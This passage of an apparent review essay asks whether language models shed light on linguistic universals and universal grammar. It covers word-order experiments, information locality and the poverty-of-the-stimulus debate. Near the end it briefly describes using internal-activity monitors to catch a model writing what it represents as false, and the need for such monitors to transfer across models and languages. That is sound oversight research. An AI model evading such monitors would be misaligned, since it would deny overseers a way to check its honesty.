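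Verkerk and colleagues began with regressions that predict one property from the other. These supported 174 of the 191 universals without any correction, but only 89 after the researchers accounted for how much related and neighbouring languages resemble each other anyway.

They then tested whether the two properties change together over time. Using 100 versions of a family tree of the world's languages, they compared a model in which X and Y come and go independently with one in which the chance of gaining or losing Y depends on whether the language has X. They counted a universal as supported only if the data were at least e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable under the second model, even at the low end of the range across trees. Sixty of the original 191 universals (31%) met this threshold.

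| Type of universal | Example of the type | Tested | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: a rarer form implies a commoner one | A language with a dual has a plural | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Narrow word order: one order implies another | A language with subject-object-verb order has postpositions | 65 | 24 (37%) |
| Broad word order: links word order to some other part of grammar | A language with subject-verb-object order is not ergative | 72 | 8 (11%) |
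| Other | If possessed nouns agree with their possessors, verbs agree with their subjects | 24 | 4 (17%) |

Sweeping claims held up poorly. One that failed was Greenberg's universal that languages with only suffixes have postpositions and languages with only prefixes have prepositions. His rule about genitives held up better. Languages with prepositions do tend to put possessors and other modifiers after the noun, but the evidence that languages with postpositions put them before it is weaker.

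The family tree is a reconstruction, and it is speculative where it joins established families. Verkerk and colleagues therefore repeated the regressions using only family membership instead of the tree, and 67 of the 89 universals held up. A universal that failed may still be true, because the threshold was strict and some tests had data on only a few hundred languages.

For the hierarchical and narrow word-order universals that passed, languages moved into the predicted combination faster than they moved out of it, and this happened repeatedly in different families and regions. This pattern is the main evidence against Dunn and colleagues. But the universals vary a lot in strength, possibly because some are stronger in certain families, so part of Dunn and colleagues' finding may stand. Verkerk and colleagues also say that their analysis can't identify causes.

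### Why a multilingual model can't confirm a universal

A model trained on existing languages learns whatever those languages have in common, including accidents of history. Suppose a researcher found that mGPT represents "has prepositions" and "puts the possessor last" along nearly the same direction. If the two properties occur together in most of mGPT's 61 training languages, training would encourage the model to link them, whether the pattern comes from human psychology or from the spread of the Indo-European languages. Treating the shared direction as evidence for the universal would therefore be circular.

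The samples are also too small. Verkerk and colleagues had well over a thousand languages, and the number of supported universals still fell by half when they corrected for history. Boguraev and colleagues studied agreement in 12 languages, all Indo-European, which leaves almost no basis for such a correction. White and Cotterell (2021) point out in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* that the world may not have enough languages for strong claims of this kind. Six yes-or-no choices about word order already give 64 combinations, and languages also differ in many other ways.

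Measuring how well models learn real languages has the same problem. Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, compared the monolingual Goldfish models for 68 languages. They calculated how many bits each model needed to encode the same translated sentences, per character of the English version. With 5 megabytes of training text, the figure was 2.13 bits for both subject-verb-object (SVO) and subject-object-verb (SOV) languages. With 1,000 megabytes, it was 1.32 for SVO languages and 1.45 for SOV languages. SOV is the most common order in the world, so inferring human preferences from what is easier for the model would give the wrong answer.

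Multilingual models differ in which word order they handle best. XGLM and mGPT did better on SVO languages, while BLOOM did better on SOV ones. Arzt and colleagues explain that 21 of BLOOM's 28 SVO languages are Niger-Congo languages, most of which have very little training text. They suspect that the SVO advantage in XGLM and mGPT also comes from the training data, since most of it remained after correcting for writing system and word complexity. Most languages with plenty of training text are SVO, and their text tends to be cleaner.

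### Real grammars compared with invented ones

Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by including invented languages. If a real word order scores better than the invented alternatives on some measure, that measure is at least a possible cause.

In *Universals of word order reflect optimization of grammars for efficient communication*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2020) used random grammars to reorder the words in annotated sentences from 51 languages, without changing the sentence trees. Each random grammar assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of 37 grammatical relations, such as "object of". A negative number puts the dependent word before its head, the main word of the phrase, and a positive number puts it after. The numbers are independent, so a random grammar is as likely to combine verb-object order with postpositions as with prepositions.

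They scored each grammar by

efficiency = parseability + 0.9 × predictability.

Parseability is how much information the string of words gives about the sentence's tree. Predictability is how well a network can guess each word from those before it. The two conflict, because if everyone always said the same sentence, the language would be perfectly predictable but communicate nothing.

Hahn and colleagues compared each language's real grammar with 50 random grammars made for that language, measuring parseability and predictability. Every real grammar beat its random alternatives on at least one measure; 90% did so on parseability and 80% on predictability. They then used a program to search for the most efficient grammars, half with the verb before the object and half with the object first. They checked these for eight of Greenberg's correlations, including the one between verb-object order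 and prepositions. All eight appeared in most of the optimised grammars. Optimising for parseability or predictability alone did not produce all eight.

Part of the reason is that the correlations keep related words close together. In "I wrote letters to friends", "to" is two words after "wrote", the verb it depends on. With a postposition, "I wrote letters friends to", it is three words after. When the verb comes last, the postposition is closer. "To" is two words from "wrote" in "friends to letters wrote" and three in "to friends letters wrote". Hahn and colleagues did not optimise for short distances, but all the optimised grammars had shorter distances than the random ones.

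This design requires less of the network than most do, because the network only needs roughly accurate estimates of parseability and predictability and does not have to learn as a child does. The results also hold up with other ways of estimating these properties. The experiment takes the trees as given, so it can explain why words come in a certain order but not why sentences have subjects and objects.

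### Do models find common word orders easier?

If ease of learning causes the universals, models might also learn the common word orders more easily. White and Cotterell tested this with small artificial languages built from made-up words. Six binary switches control orderings such as subject and verb phrase, verb and object, and adjective and noun, which gives 64 languages. Japanese corresponds roughly to 000000 and English to 011101. The languages have the same sentences except for word order, so any difference in perplexity must come from the network.

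White and Cotterell's recurrent networks did about equally well on all 64 languages. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, did much better on some than on others, but these weren't the ones with the word orders that humans use most. They did about as well on object-verb-subject order, which is extremely rare, as on subject-object-verb order. They also did no better overall on harmonic languages, which consistently put the head first or consistently put it last, even though real languages tend to be harmonic.

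Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, suspected that standard networks lack some human limitations. They trained 23 types of model on a slightly altered set of 64 languages. Some models built a syntax tree as they processed each sentence, and some had less access to earlier words. The researchers then correlated each model's perplexity with the frequency of each word-order combination among 1,616 real languages.

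Most of the models, including the standard transformer, matched real word-order frequencies better than chance. This seems to contradict White and Cotterell, but they had focused on the order of subject, object and verb, where models do worst. Models that built syntax trees generally matched better, particularly those that started each phrase only after reading its first part. Parsing this way is difficult for sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which people also find hard. Models with limited memory also matched better, but only when Kuribayashi and colleagues left out one class of tree-building models.

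None of the models got the order of subject, object and verb right. Object-verb-subject order was too easy for them, and subject-verb-object order was too hard. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people tend to identify the doer of an action first, and that the models lack this bias. The study's artificial languages also have no meaning, so the models could not learn from them that subjects are usually people and objects are usually things.

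Later experiments make it harder to say that transformers have any fixed preference. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) reports a moderate match between how well models handled 96 artificial languages and how common their word orders are in real languages. Simple recurrent networks came closest, while transformers did worst when test sentences were longer than training sentences. Arzt and colleagues expanded the set to 192 languages, covering all six orders of subject, object and verb. SOV was the easiest order for their transformers with 5 megabytes of text, but with 10 megabytes the three orders with the verb before the subject were the easiest and SVO was the hardest. The transformers always did better with relative clauses before the noun ("the milk-drinking cat" rather than "the cat that drinks milk"), although about four times as many real languages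 put them after it.

A ranking that changes when the amount of text doubles is a poor basis for explaining patterns that have lasted for thousands of years. Arzt and colleagues found the opposite preferences when they trained the same type of network on real languages, and concluded that training data matters more than architecture. They have not shown which aspect of the data is responsible. Real text has meaning, which artificial text lacks, and the two also differ in quality. Either difference could have reversed the ranking.

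### Implausible versions of English and Japanese

The other way to invent a language is to rewrite real text. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* altered 100 million words each of English and Japanese Wikipedia. Each version breaks one of five correlations. For example, one version of English puts objects before verbs but keeps its prepositions. English mostly puts heads first and Japanese puts them last, so using both languages helps to separate a preference for consistency from a preference for one direction.

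They trained GPT-2 and a BERT-style model three times each on every version. The table shows how many of the ten altered versions were significantly harder than the real language.

| Measure | Harder versions, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity at the end of training | 1 |
| Perplexity throughout training | 5 |
| Choosing the right order for the altered construction | 10 |
| General grammar tests | 6 |

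The single result in the first row is less discouraging than it looks, because the test compared only six pairs of models and could reach significance only if the real language did better in all six. The test in the second row can reach significance too easily, because it treats 12 measurements of the same model during training as independent.

All five harder versions in the second row were English. A preference for consistency should have made both English and Japanese harder to learn when altered. A preference for putting heads first would make only the English versions harder, since altering Japanese moves heads forward. The perplexity results fit the heads-first preference somewhat better.

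The results for the altered construction do favour consistency, because they go in the same direction in both languages. But errors in the rewriting also affect these results most. When Xu and colleagues checked the swaps of verb and object in English by hand, only about three quarters were correct. The new order is therefore applied inconsistently in the training text, which would make it harder for a model to learn even if the order itself were no harder. They acknowledge that noise could account for some or all of their findings.

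### Information locality

In the experiments on impossible languages, GPT-2 seemed to learn best when words that help to predict each other were close together. This property, called information locality, may also explain why languages are organised into words and phrases. Saarland University (2025) gives the example of "green five the cars", a scrambled version of the German for "the five green cars". "Green" helps more than "five" to predict the noun, so information locality favours putting "green" next to it.

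Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, measure this by how much a listener has to remember. Suppose a tiny language names two animals in a row, each equally likely to be a cat ("mi") or a dog ("wu"), so that "miwu" means a cat and then a dog. After "m", a listener needs to remember one bit of information to predict the "i". After "mi" the listener needs to remember nothing, and after "miw" one bit again. If the language instead interleaves the two words, the same message becomes "mwiu". The listener then needs one bit after "m", two bits after "mw", because both words are unfinished, and one bit after "mwi". The average over these three points doubles from 2/3 of a bit to 4/3, although the messages and their lengths are the same.

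Futrell and Hahn call the information that any predictor must keep about the past in order to predict the future "predictive information". They calculate it as

E = (h₁ − h) + (h₂ − h) + (h₃ − h) + ...

Here h₁ is the average uncertainty about a symbol with no context, h₂ is the uncertainty given the symbol before it, h₃ is the uncertainty given the two before it, and so on. These values approach h as the context grows. If nearby symbols are enough to predict a symbol well, the terms shrink quickly and E is small.

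In 61 languages, real words had lower predictive information than versions with their sounds scrambled. Word endings in five languages and adjective–noun pairs in twelve also scored lower than most rearranged alternatives. The result closest to a typological universal is that orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun (as in "the three cute cats") are more common across languages when they have lower predictive information (r = −0.69). Futrell and Hahn measured how common each order is by counting groups of related languages, which partly corrects for common descent. They used German text to estimate how often the words occur together, but other sources gave a similar trend.

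A related study, *Morpheme Ordering Across Languages Reflects Optimization for Processing Efficiency*, examined the order of parts within words in six languages. Optimising for the trade-off between memory and predictability recovered another of Greenberg's universals, that a plural ending usually comes between the noun and its case ending. For example, Hungarian "embereknek" ("to people") is made up of "ember" ("person"), the plural ending "-ek" and the case ending "-nek" ("to").

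Predictive information is the same forwards and backwards. "The three cute cats" scores the same as "cats cute three the", so the 24 possible orders of these words give only 12 different scores. The measure can therefore help to explain why certain words are neighbours, but not why one comes first. Kuribayashi's models also failed to explain which comes first. Subject-verb-object order is very common, while its mirror image, object-verb-subject, is very rare. Both results suggest that the position of the subject needs a separate explanation, perhaps the tendency to mention the doer first.

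Futrell and Hahn also suggest that language models work so well because human languages have a structure that makes the next word relatively easy to predict. If so, real languages suit any learner that predicts words in sequence, whatever gave them this structure, and it is hardly surprising that models often learn them faster than scrambled ones.

### From "easier for a model" to "commoner among languages"

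Even if models reliably learned the common word orders more easily, that would not show that ease of learning made those orders common. Researchers would also have to establish that the same orders are easier for people, and that small differences in ease change languages over many generations.

The evidence that people prefer harmonic languages is better than the evidence that transformers do. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which English-speaking adults and children learned harmonic artificial languages more readily than inconsistent ones. Speakers of non-harmonic languages did too, so learners probably don't just prefer whatever resembles their native language. Xu and colleagues argue that models can help to show where this preference comes from. Transformers also work well on images and proteins, so if they prefer harmonic languages too, the preference doesn't require a bias specific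 to language. The reasoning is valid, but it is uncertain whether transformers have this preference, because their preferences vary so much between experiments. Ziv and colleagues object that weak typological tendencies don't belong in an argument about how the language faculty shapes the world's languages. Their objection limits what such experiments can show about universal grammar, but the experiments can still help to explain the tendencies themselves.

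The effect of many generations is mostly an assumption. Kuribayashi and colleagues state it openly:

frequency(o) ∝ −cost(o).

Word orders that are harder to process should be rarer. Hahn and colleagues leave open whether speakers seek out efficient habits or learners introduce them, and Futrell and Hahn also leave the mechanism to future work.

The formula leaves out the rates at which languages change. Suppose that in each century 4% of inconsistent languages become harmonic and 1% of harmonic ones become inconsistent. In the long run, 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, will be harmonic, whatever the starting point. This share depends on the ratio of the two rates, so even a small difference in ease could have a large effect if it influences them. But other things also influence the rates, including how new prepositions develop. When a verb meaning "give" comes to mean "for" in a language that puts verbs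 before their objects, it becomes a preposition, which makes the language more harmonic even if nobody finds harmonic languages easier.

Experiments can simulate how language passes from one generation of learners to the next. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), people studied a set of sequences and then recalled them, and the next person studied what they had recalled, including the mistakes. Over time the sequences developed statistical properties like those of language, although the task involved no language or communication. Limits on memory can therefore create structure when people learn from one another, but the experiment did not test any particular universal. Arzt and colleagues describe similar work in which networks that communicate began with a language that mixed several word orders equally and settled on one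 dominant order, more strongly in larger groups.

The frequencies that the models are supposed to match can also reflect common descent. Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that they counted individual languages without correcting for it. A word order can be common because a large family inherited it, without any influence from human psychology, so a model that matched those counts perfectly would be matching some accidents of history.

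It would be better to test models on the 60 universals that survived the correction. Most experiments with invented languages concern word order, where about a third of the proposed universals held up. Hierarchical universals have hardly been tested on models, though 80% of them held up. Researchers could compare models trained on a version of English that has a dual (a form for exactly two things) but no plural with models trained on a version that has a plural but no dual. They could also train models on languages that break universals that failed the correction, such as the supposed link between suffixes and postpositions. If ease of learning explains the universals, breaking these should make a language little harder for a model to learn than breaking the ones that survived would.

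## Does the evidence support, refute or sidestep universal grammar?

People have used language models to argue for three incompatible conclusions about universal grammar. Some argue that the features multilingual models share reflect an innate core common to all languages. Others argue that the models' success shows children need no innate grammar. Many linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that we can learn nothing about human biology from a network built by engineers. None of these arguments works as it stands, but a more modest version of the argument against universal grammar does.

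### Do shared features support universal grammar?

The supporting argument has three steps:

1. Multilingual models handle the grammar of different languages with common features.
2. So the languages themselves have a common grammatical structure.
3. An innate faculty that all speakers have is the best explanation of this structure.

The evidence supports reasonably well the claim that multilingual models share representations of grammar across languages, at least for number, gender and tense in small open models such as Llama-3-8B. Inferring that the languages themselves share this grammar is less secure, because some of the overlap in the models comes from shared vocabulary, meaning or the way linguists label sentences. English and Spanish clearly do share a lot of grammar, but linguists can establish that without neural networks.

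The argument fails at the step to an innate faculty. Common descent, ease of processing and a shared world could also give languages a common structure, and a model would pick it up from text whatever its source. Bayes' rule shows how little the finding can then contribute:

odds after = odds before × P(E | U) / P(E | not U).

Suppose someone starts with even odds on universal grammar, and expects multilingual models to have features shared across languages with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Finding such features raises the odds from 1 to 1.125, so the probability of universal grammar rises from 50% to about 53%. These numbers are illustrative, but it is hard to see why the 0.8 should be much lower.

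The shared features found so far, such as plural, past tense and feminine gender, also fit poorly with the current version of universal grammar. Its core is Merge, the operation that combines two objects into a set, and Merge includes none of these features. The sentence trees that Chi and colleagues recovered from multilingual BERT are closer to what Merge would produce, but a learner could develop trees simply because they help to predict text.

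To make the case for universal grammar, researchers would need a finding that it predicts and its rivals do not. The best candidate would be a case where children in many unrelated places master a rule with no obvious use in communication, but networks fail to learn it from only as much language as a child hears. That would be much better evidence for an innate grammar than any number of features shared across languages, such as plurals.

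### The poverty of the stimulus

The idea that children know more than they could have learned from what they hear is the oldest argument for universal grammar. It is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Children reliably acquire a certain rule.
2. What they hear also fits other rules, which they never adopt.
3. So they must bring something to the task that favours the right rule.
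4. What they bring is innate and specific to language.

The standard example is the English yes-no question. A child who hears "Is the man happy?" could conclude that the first auxiliary in the sentence moves to the front, rather than the auxiliary of the main clause. Only longer questions, such as "Is the tall man who is from Italy happy?", distinguish the two rules, and Chomsky thought children might hardly ever hear one. The first-auxiliary rule would produce "Is the tall man who from Italy is happy?", a mistake children don't seem to make.

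Almost everyone agrees that children need some bias to learn a language. As Futrell and Mahowald explain, any finite set of data fits many hypotheses equally well, so a learner that goes beyond the data must have some reason to prefer one of them. It therefore makes no sense to ask how much a learner could learn without any bias. Researchers disagree about whether the bias has to be specific to language.

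Generative linguists had good reason to think that children are born with limits on the languages they can learn. The conventional wisdom about learning in general was that a learner must be restricted to a small set of hypotheses, or it will just memorise its data. Human languages also seem to vary only within limits. One set of innate restrictions could explain both how children learn language and why languages are alike.

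Futrell and Mahowald argue that neural networks have undermined the first half of this reasoning. As a network gets more parameters, its errors on new data first fall and then rise, because it begins to memorise its training examples. With still more parameters, the errors often fall again, a pattern called double descent. A network that could memorise everything may still generalise well, because training steers it towards simple solutions without ruling out the others. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that hard innate restrictions remain a viable hypothesis, but that linguists can no longer say learning would be impossible without them.

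McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. But according to Futrell and Mahowald, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure. In another experiment, Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are", although the training text never showed which noun mattered when two came before the verb. So a network with no built-in grammar can favour structure over word order, and whether it does can depend on something as general as its training objective.

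### Do language models refute universal grammar?

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi (2023) went much further in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. Futrell and Mahowald associate Piantadosi with the view that traditional theories of grammar were of no help in building the only machines that use language as people do, and that linguists should therefore rebuild their theory on neural networks. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) similarly argues from the models' success that a general-purpose network can learn a language if it learns to reduce its prediction errors, can track long-distance associations and has a large body of text. Lupyan thinks that if the network does this without conforming to Chomsky's syntax, that is a problem for the syntax.

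As an argument against universal grammar in people, this needs four premises:

1. Language models acquire grammar, including abstractions that hold across languages.
2. They have no innate bias of the relevant kind.
3. They learn from data comparable to a child's.
4. If a model can do without an innate grammar, children do without one too.

Roni Katzir replied to Piantadosi in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023). Among other objections, Katzir argues that a theory of human language must distinguish what speakers know, which linguists call competence, from how well they perform. It must also distinguish how grammatical a sentence is from how probable it is. Katzir says language models make neither distinction. People who stumble over "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" can usually work it out with pencil and paper, which suggests that they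 knew the rule but ran out of memory. In a later paper, Fox and Katzir say that networks also make errors, but have no error-free competence behind them.

Futrell and Mahowald answer that researchers can make a similar distinction within a network, between the information in its activity and how well a classifier extracts it. They add that linguists also observe only performance in people and infer competence from it. In one set of agreement sentences, GPT-2 gave the right verb the higher probability after every plural subject and after 79% of singular ones. People score about 85% on the same kind of sentence, and nobody concludes from this that they have not learned agreement. The reply seems right for mechanical tests of agreement, but it does not show how far the models' knowledge extends to rarer constructions.

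### Are the models free of relevant biases?

In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Emmanuel Chemla and Ryan Nefdt (2024) doubt that the success of language models shows that a learner can do without an evolved bias for language. They point out that a successful model is the product of two kinds of optimisation. Training adjusts its parameters, which people usually compare to a child's learning. But before that, engineers tried many designs and kept the ones that handled language well, which is more like natural selection. A model's design could therefore contain the equivalent of an evolved bias for language, even though nobody wrote a grammar rule into it.

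This is a serious objection, but it doesn't restore the case for universal grammar in the traditional sense. The same type of network also works well on images and proteins, so the selection has not produced a design that is good only at language. The biases researchers have identified, such as one toward information locality in GPT-2, make some languages harder to learn without making any of them unlearnable.

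In their commentary *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, Heinz and Rawski (2026) reject this contrast between soft and hard biases. They argue that every learner has a fixed set of hypotheses it can compute, and that supposedly general biases turn out to be specific to some kind of problem. Futrell and Mahowald reply that in this sense every possible learner has hard, specific constraints, so the terms no longer distinguish anything. Their reply is more convincing, because universal grammar was always a stronger claim than that learners have limits. They also say explicitly that models are no argument against innate biases. The models do count against the view that these biases must be narrowly linguistic and absolute.

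### Do the models learn from what a child hears?

The largest language models clearly learn from far more words than a child does. Wilcox and Newport (2026), in *LLMs as a platform for studying constraint interaction*, compare 30 trillion words for a large language model with roughly 100 million for a person, a ratio of 300,000 to one. By a common estimate, a child hears seven to ten million words a year, so reaching 100 million takes at least ten years, and the child has mastered most of the grammar long before that.

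Fairer tests use models trained on child-sized data. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words. Wilcox and Newport judge that these models still fall short of people. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the classic argument by training networks on transcripts of speech to children and testing them on questions. The networks' answers fitted the first-auxiliary rule better than the correct, structural rule. Ahuja and colleagues' models therefore show that a network can favour the structural rule, but not that a network trained on what a child hears will do so.

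The hardest cases for the models are probably island constraints. An island is a part of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of. From "Ann heard the claim that Bob stole a car", English speakers do not form "What did Ann hear the claim that Bob stole?", although the meaning would be clear. Lidz and Howitt (2026), in *LLMs are not children*, acknowledge that models learn to avoid some island violations in questions, though less reliably than people. But the same restriction applies to constructions that look quite different, such as "It was a car that Ann heard the claim that Bob stole", and it appears in unrelated languages. When Howitt and colleagues gave a model extra training on grammatical sentences of the "It was a car that ..." type, it learned the restriction for those sentences but lost it for another type ("The car is easy to ..."). A child who treated all these constructions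 as one phenomenon would not lose the restriction in one while learning it in another.

Lidz and Howitt also report that infants already represent this kind of long-distance relation at 18 months. At ten million words a year, they would have heard at most 15 million words by then.

The evidence does not show that an innate grammar explains why children learn language from far less data than neural networks. Futrell and Mahowald point out that networks with sentence structure built in, in various ways, needed somewhat less data but remained far behind children. They also cite an estimate by Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) that syntax makes up only a very small part of the information a person needs to learn a language. Most of the rest is presumably vocabulary, which no version of universal grammar supplies.

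Unlike a model trained only on text, children also see what people are talking about and get answers. Lampinen (2026), in *Rich data drive generalization*, describes artificial agents that learned to follow instructions in a simulated three-dimensional world. They understood new combinations of words much better than agents that learned the same tasks from still images of that world. If richer experience improves language learning this much, a text-only model could fail on 15 million words for reasons unrelated to innate grammar.

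But children sometimes end up with more structure than their input contains, which richer experience doesn't obviously explain. Wilcox and Newport cite studies of children, including one learning American Sign Language, who received inconsistent input and made the language more regular. Adults often don't do this, and neither do language models. An innate bias is a natural explanation, though a general preference for regularity would explain this as well as a grammatical one.

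### From "unnecessary" to "absent"

Even if a model learned English perfectly from child-sized data, with no bias specific to language, children might still have an innate grammar. Resnik (2026), in *Are language models models?*, gives an example from biology. Sharks and dolphins both hunt in the sea, but sharks find prey by detecting electric fields and dolphins by using echoes. A biologist who had studied only sharks could prove that a predator doesn't need echolocation, but would be wrong to conclude that dolphins don't have it.

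The perfect model would shift the burden of proof. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, children must have an innate grammar because they could not learn a language without one. If learning without one is possible, linguists need direct evidence that children have an innate grammar. Such evidence may exist, for instance in genetics, in the brain or in the mistakes that children do and don't make.

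Existing language models have made it likely that grammar can be learned without innate linguistic rules, given enough text. They have not shown that it can be learned from a child's experience, which was always the more important question in the argument for innate rules.

### Are language models simply irrelevant?

Universal grammar is a hypothesis about humans' genetic capacity for language. Language models have no genes or childhood, and they share no evolutionary history with us. On the view that they sidestep the question, their success or failure at any linguistic task should not change what we believe about how children learn language.

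In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis and colleagues argue that human language is a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, and that strings of words are only its outward form. A language model analyses the strings. Children also go through stages in which they use structures that the adults around them do not, and they need very little input, whereas models need enormous amounts. Even if children and models produced the same sentences, they would have reached them in different ways.

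Evidence for such differences comes from a comparison between a computational model and children learning Finnish and Polish, described in *No usage-based linguistics without language use* (Bunzeck et al., 2026). Both learned the verb endings in a similar order, except that the model learned the ending for "you" well before the one for "I", because "you" forms are very frequent in what children hear. The children learned "I" first, presumably because they wanted to talk about themselves.

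Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, extend the objection to the tests themselves. Linguists designed many of these tests to reveal competence in people, assuming that the people tested have a human language faculty. A model can produce the right output by different means, just as aeroplanes fly differently from birds, so passing doesn't show that it has the competence the test was meant to detect. Callegari and Simonsen accept performance tests as measures of what models do and object only to conclusions about competence.

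Resnik makes the objection more precise by using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. Resnik finds language models implausible as models of people at all three. At the implementation level, nobody thinks that their machinery resembles the brain's. At the algorithmic level, Resnik imagines aliens who read everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists, and asks why we should expect their brains to work like ours. At the computational level, a description of the problem still leaves researchers to find out how the brain solves it. Resnik is happy to use the models as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is.

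Futrell and Mahowald expect systems that solve the same hard problem to converge on similar solutions, because a problem with many competing demands has few solutions. Artificial vision networks, for example, developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. Resnik replies that language breaks down into several very different problems, so the comparison with vision is doubtful. Wilcox and Newport raise an objection that is harder to answer. Learning from 30 trillion words may not be the same problem as learning from 100 million, and if it isn't, there is no reason to expect the same solution.

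The sceptics currently have the stronger argument about how people process language. But models are still relevant to universal grammar, because the case for it has rested partly on claims about learners in general. No network can refute the claim that human children use an innate grammar. But some arguments make the broader claim that no learner could acquire a particular grammar from particular data without innate linguistic constraints, and a single network that did so would refute it.

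In a 2015 review quoted by Futrell and Mahowald, Everaert, Chomsky and colleagues maintained that statistical methods could not distinguish certain acceptable questions from unacceptable ones unless someone built in the right formal structures. Anyone who argues this way makes engineered learners relevant. A linguist can avoid this by defending universal grammar on biological evidence alone, but then has to give up the poverty of the stimulus as an argument.

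### The c-command thought experiment

Futrell and Mahowald use an imaginary experiment on c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence tree, to discuss what a model would have to contain to be informative. Roughly, a phrase c-commands whatever is inside the phrase it combines with. In "Mary's brother admires himself", the phrase "Mary's brother" combines with "admires himself", so it c-commands "himself". "Mary" does not, because it is inside the longer phrase "Mary's brother". The usual explanation of why "Mary's brother admires herself" is wrong is that "Mary" does not c-command "herself", even though "Mary" is a female name and occurs earlier in the sentence.

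Suppose that researchers calculate a representation for every pair of words in a sentence, and find one neuron that is positive whenever the first word c-commands the second and negative otherwise. Futrell and Mahowald would conclude that keeping track of c-command helps to predict English. They would also conclude that a learner can discover c-command with little built-in bias towards language, so we should be less confident that children need universal grammar to acquire it. In their view, researchers could then compare how clearly models represent c-command and rival relations, and use the network as a hypothesis about how neurons in a brain might encode c-command.

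If researchers found no c-command neuron, we would learn much less. They might have used the wrong method, the model might not use c-command even though people rely on it, or people might not use it either. Futrell and Mahowald stress that no real experiment would give such a clean result.

Heinz and Rawski object that this approach is circular because the researcher starts with a linguist's concept, looks for something that correlates with it, and then treats the correlation as a discovery. The criticism is fair when a neuron merely correlates with the concept, but an intervention would partly answer it. If reversing the neuron's sign made the model write "herself" after "Mary's brother admires", the neuron would have the role that the theory assigns to c-command, whatever we call it.

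A more basic weakness of the conclusion about universal grammar is that it depends on how much text the model was trained on. A c-command neuron in a model trained on trillions of words would show that the relation can be learned from that much text, but finding one in a model trained on ten million words would challenge the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

### What do other languages add?

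The imaginary model has learned only English, and most of the real evidence concerns English too. Ármannsson and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English*, think this reliance on English undermines general conclusions. They tested models on a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best of the models that were state of the art in 2024 was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Children seem to have mastered the pattern after about 20 million words, while the largest collection of Icelandic text online has 2.6 billion.

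This result is awkward for the claim that models have mastered grammar in general, though newer models may do better. But it isn't evidence for universal grammar, because this is not a case of poverty of the stimulus. Ármannsson and colleagues found no exceptions to the pattern in the collection they searched, so the models missed something that was plainly there.

Universal grammar is supposed to hold for all languages, but another commentator, Tripp (2026), notes that most languages have far too little text to train a large model, and that text leaves out sign languages altogether.

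Futrell and Mahowald agree that researchers should study more languages, but deny that the focus on English makes the existing results uninformative. They argue that children learn all languages at roughly the same pace, and that it would be very surprising if a general-purpose learner could acquire English but not Icelandic, even in principle. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about what is learnable in principle, but it doesn't support claims about how efficiently models learn, which are the ones the Icelandic result calls into question.

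An English-only model is therefore enough to refute the claim that no learner can acquire a grammar without innate linguistic rules. Features shared across languages make it less likely that the model relies on superficial tricks, since a trick based on English word order or endings should not carry over to Turkish. Futrell and Mahowald cite the experiments of Papadimitriou and colleagues and of Brinkmann and colleagues to make this point. Shared features also bear on a part of universal grammar that English alone can't test, the idea that languages have categories in common because every child starts with the same list. Llama and Aya started with no such list and still learned features for number and tense that work in several languages. A common set of categories can evidently come from the data, at least when one learner gets the data from all the languages together.

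Multilingual models are a worse comparison with children than English-only models are, because they can learn a distinction from a language in which the evidence is plentiful and apply it to one in which the evidence is scarce. A child who grows up with one language has no such help. If a multilingual model gets a rare Spanish construction right, it may have learned the relevant abstraction from English, so we can't infer much from its success about whether Spanish alone contains enough evidence.

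Researchers could measure how much other languages help a multilingual model by training one model on 20 million words of Spanish and another on the same Spanish text plus text in several other languages. If only the multilingual model learned a rule that all Spanish-speaking children learn, the children would need another source for it, possibly an innate bias. Island constraints would be a good first test because they apply in unrelated languages and seem to have little to do with meaning. If separate models each learned the same island constraints from only as much of one language as a child hears, that would be stronger evidence against universal grammar than any feature a multilingual model shares across languages.

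## Can we predict which abstractions future models will share?

Shared features are weak evidence about universal grammar, but they might help researchers predict which features future models will form. If training on text in many languages led Llama and Aya to form features for grammatical number, other models trained on such text will probably form them too.

Predicting which abstractions future models will share matters for AI safety because researchers often read a model's internal activity to check what it is doing. Suppose they find a direction that is active when a model writes something it has represented as false. To use it on the next model, they will have to find it again there, which is possible only if the new model represents the same distinction. Multilingual models pose a smaller version of this problem, since a monitor built from English examples also has to work when the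 model writes in Thai.

### Reasons to expect convergence

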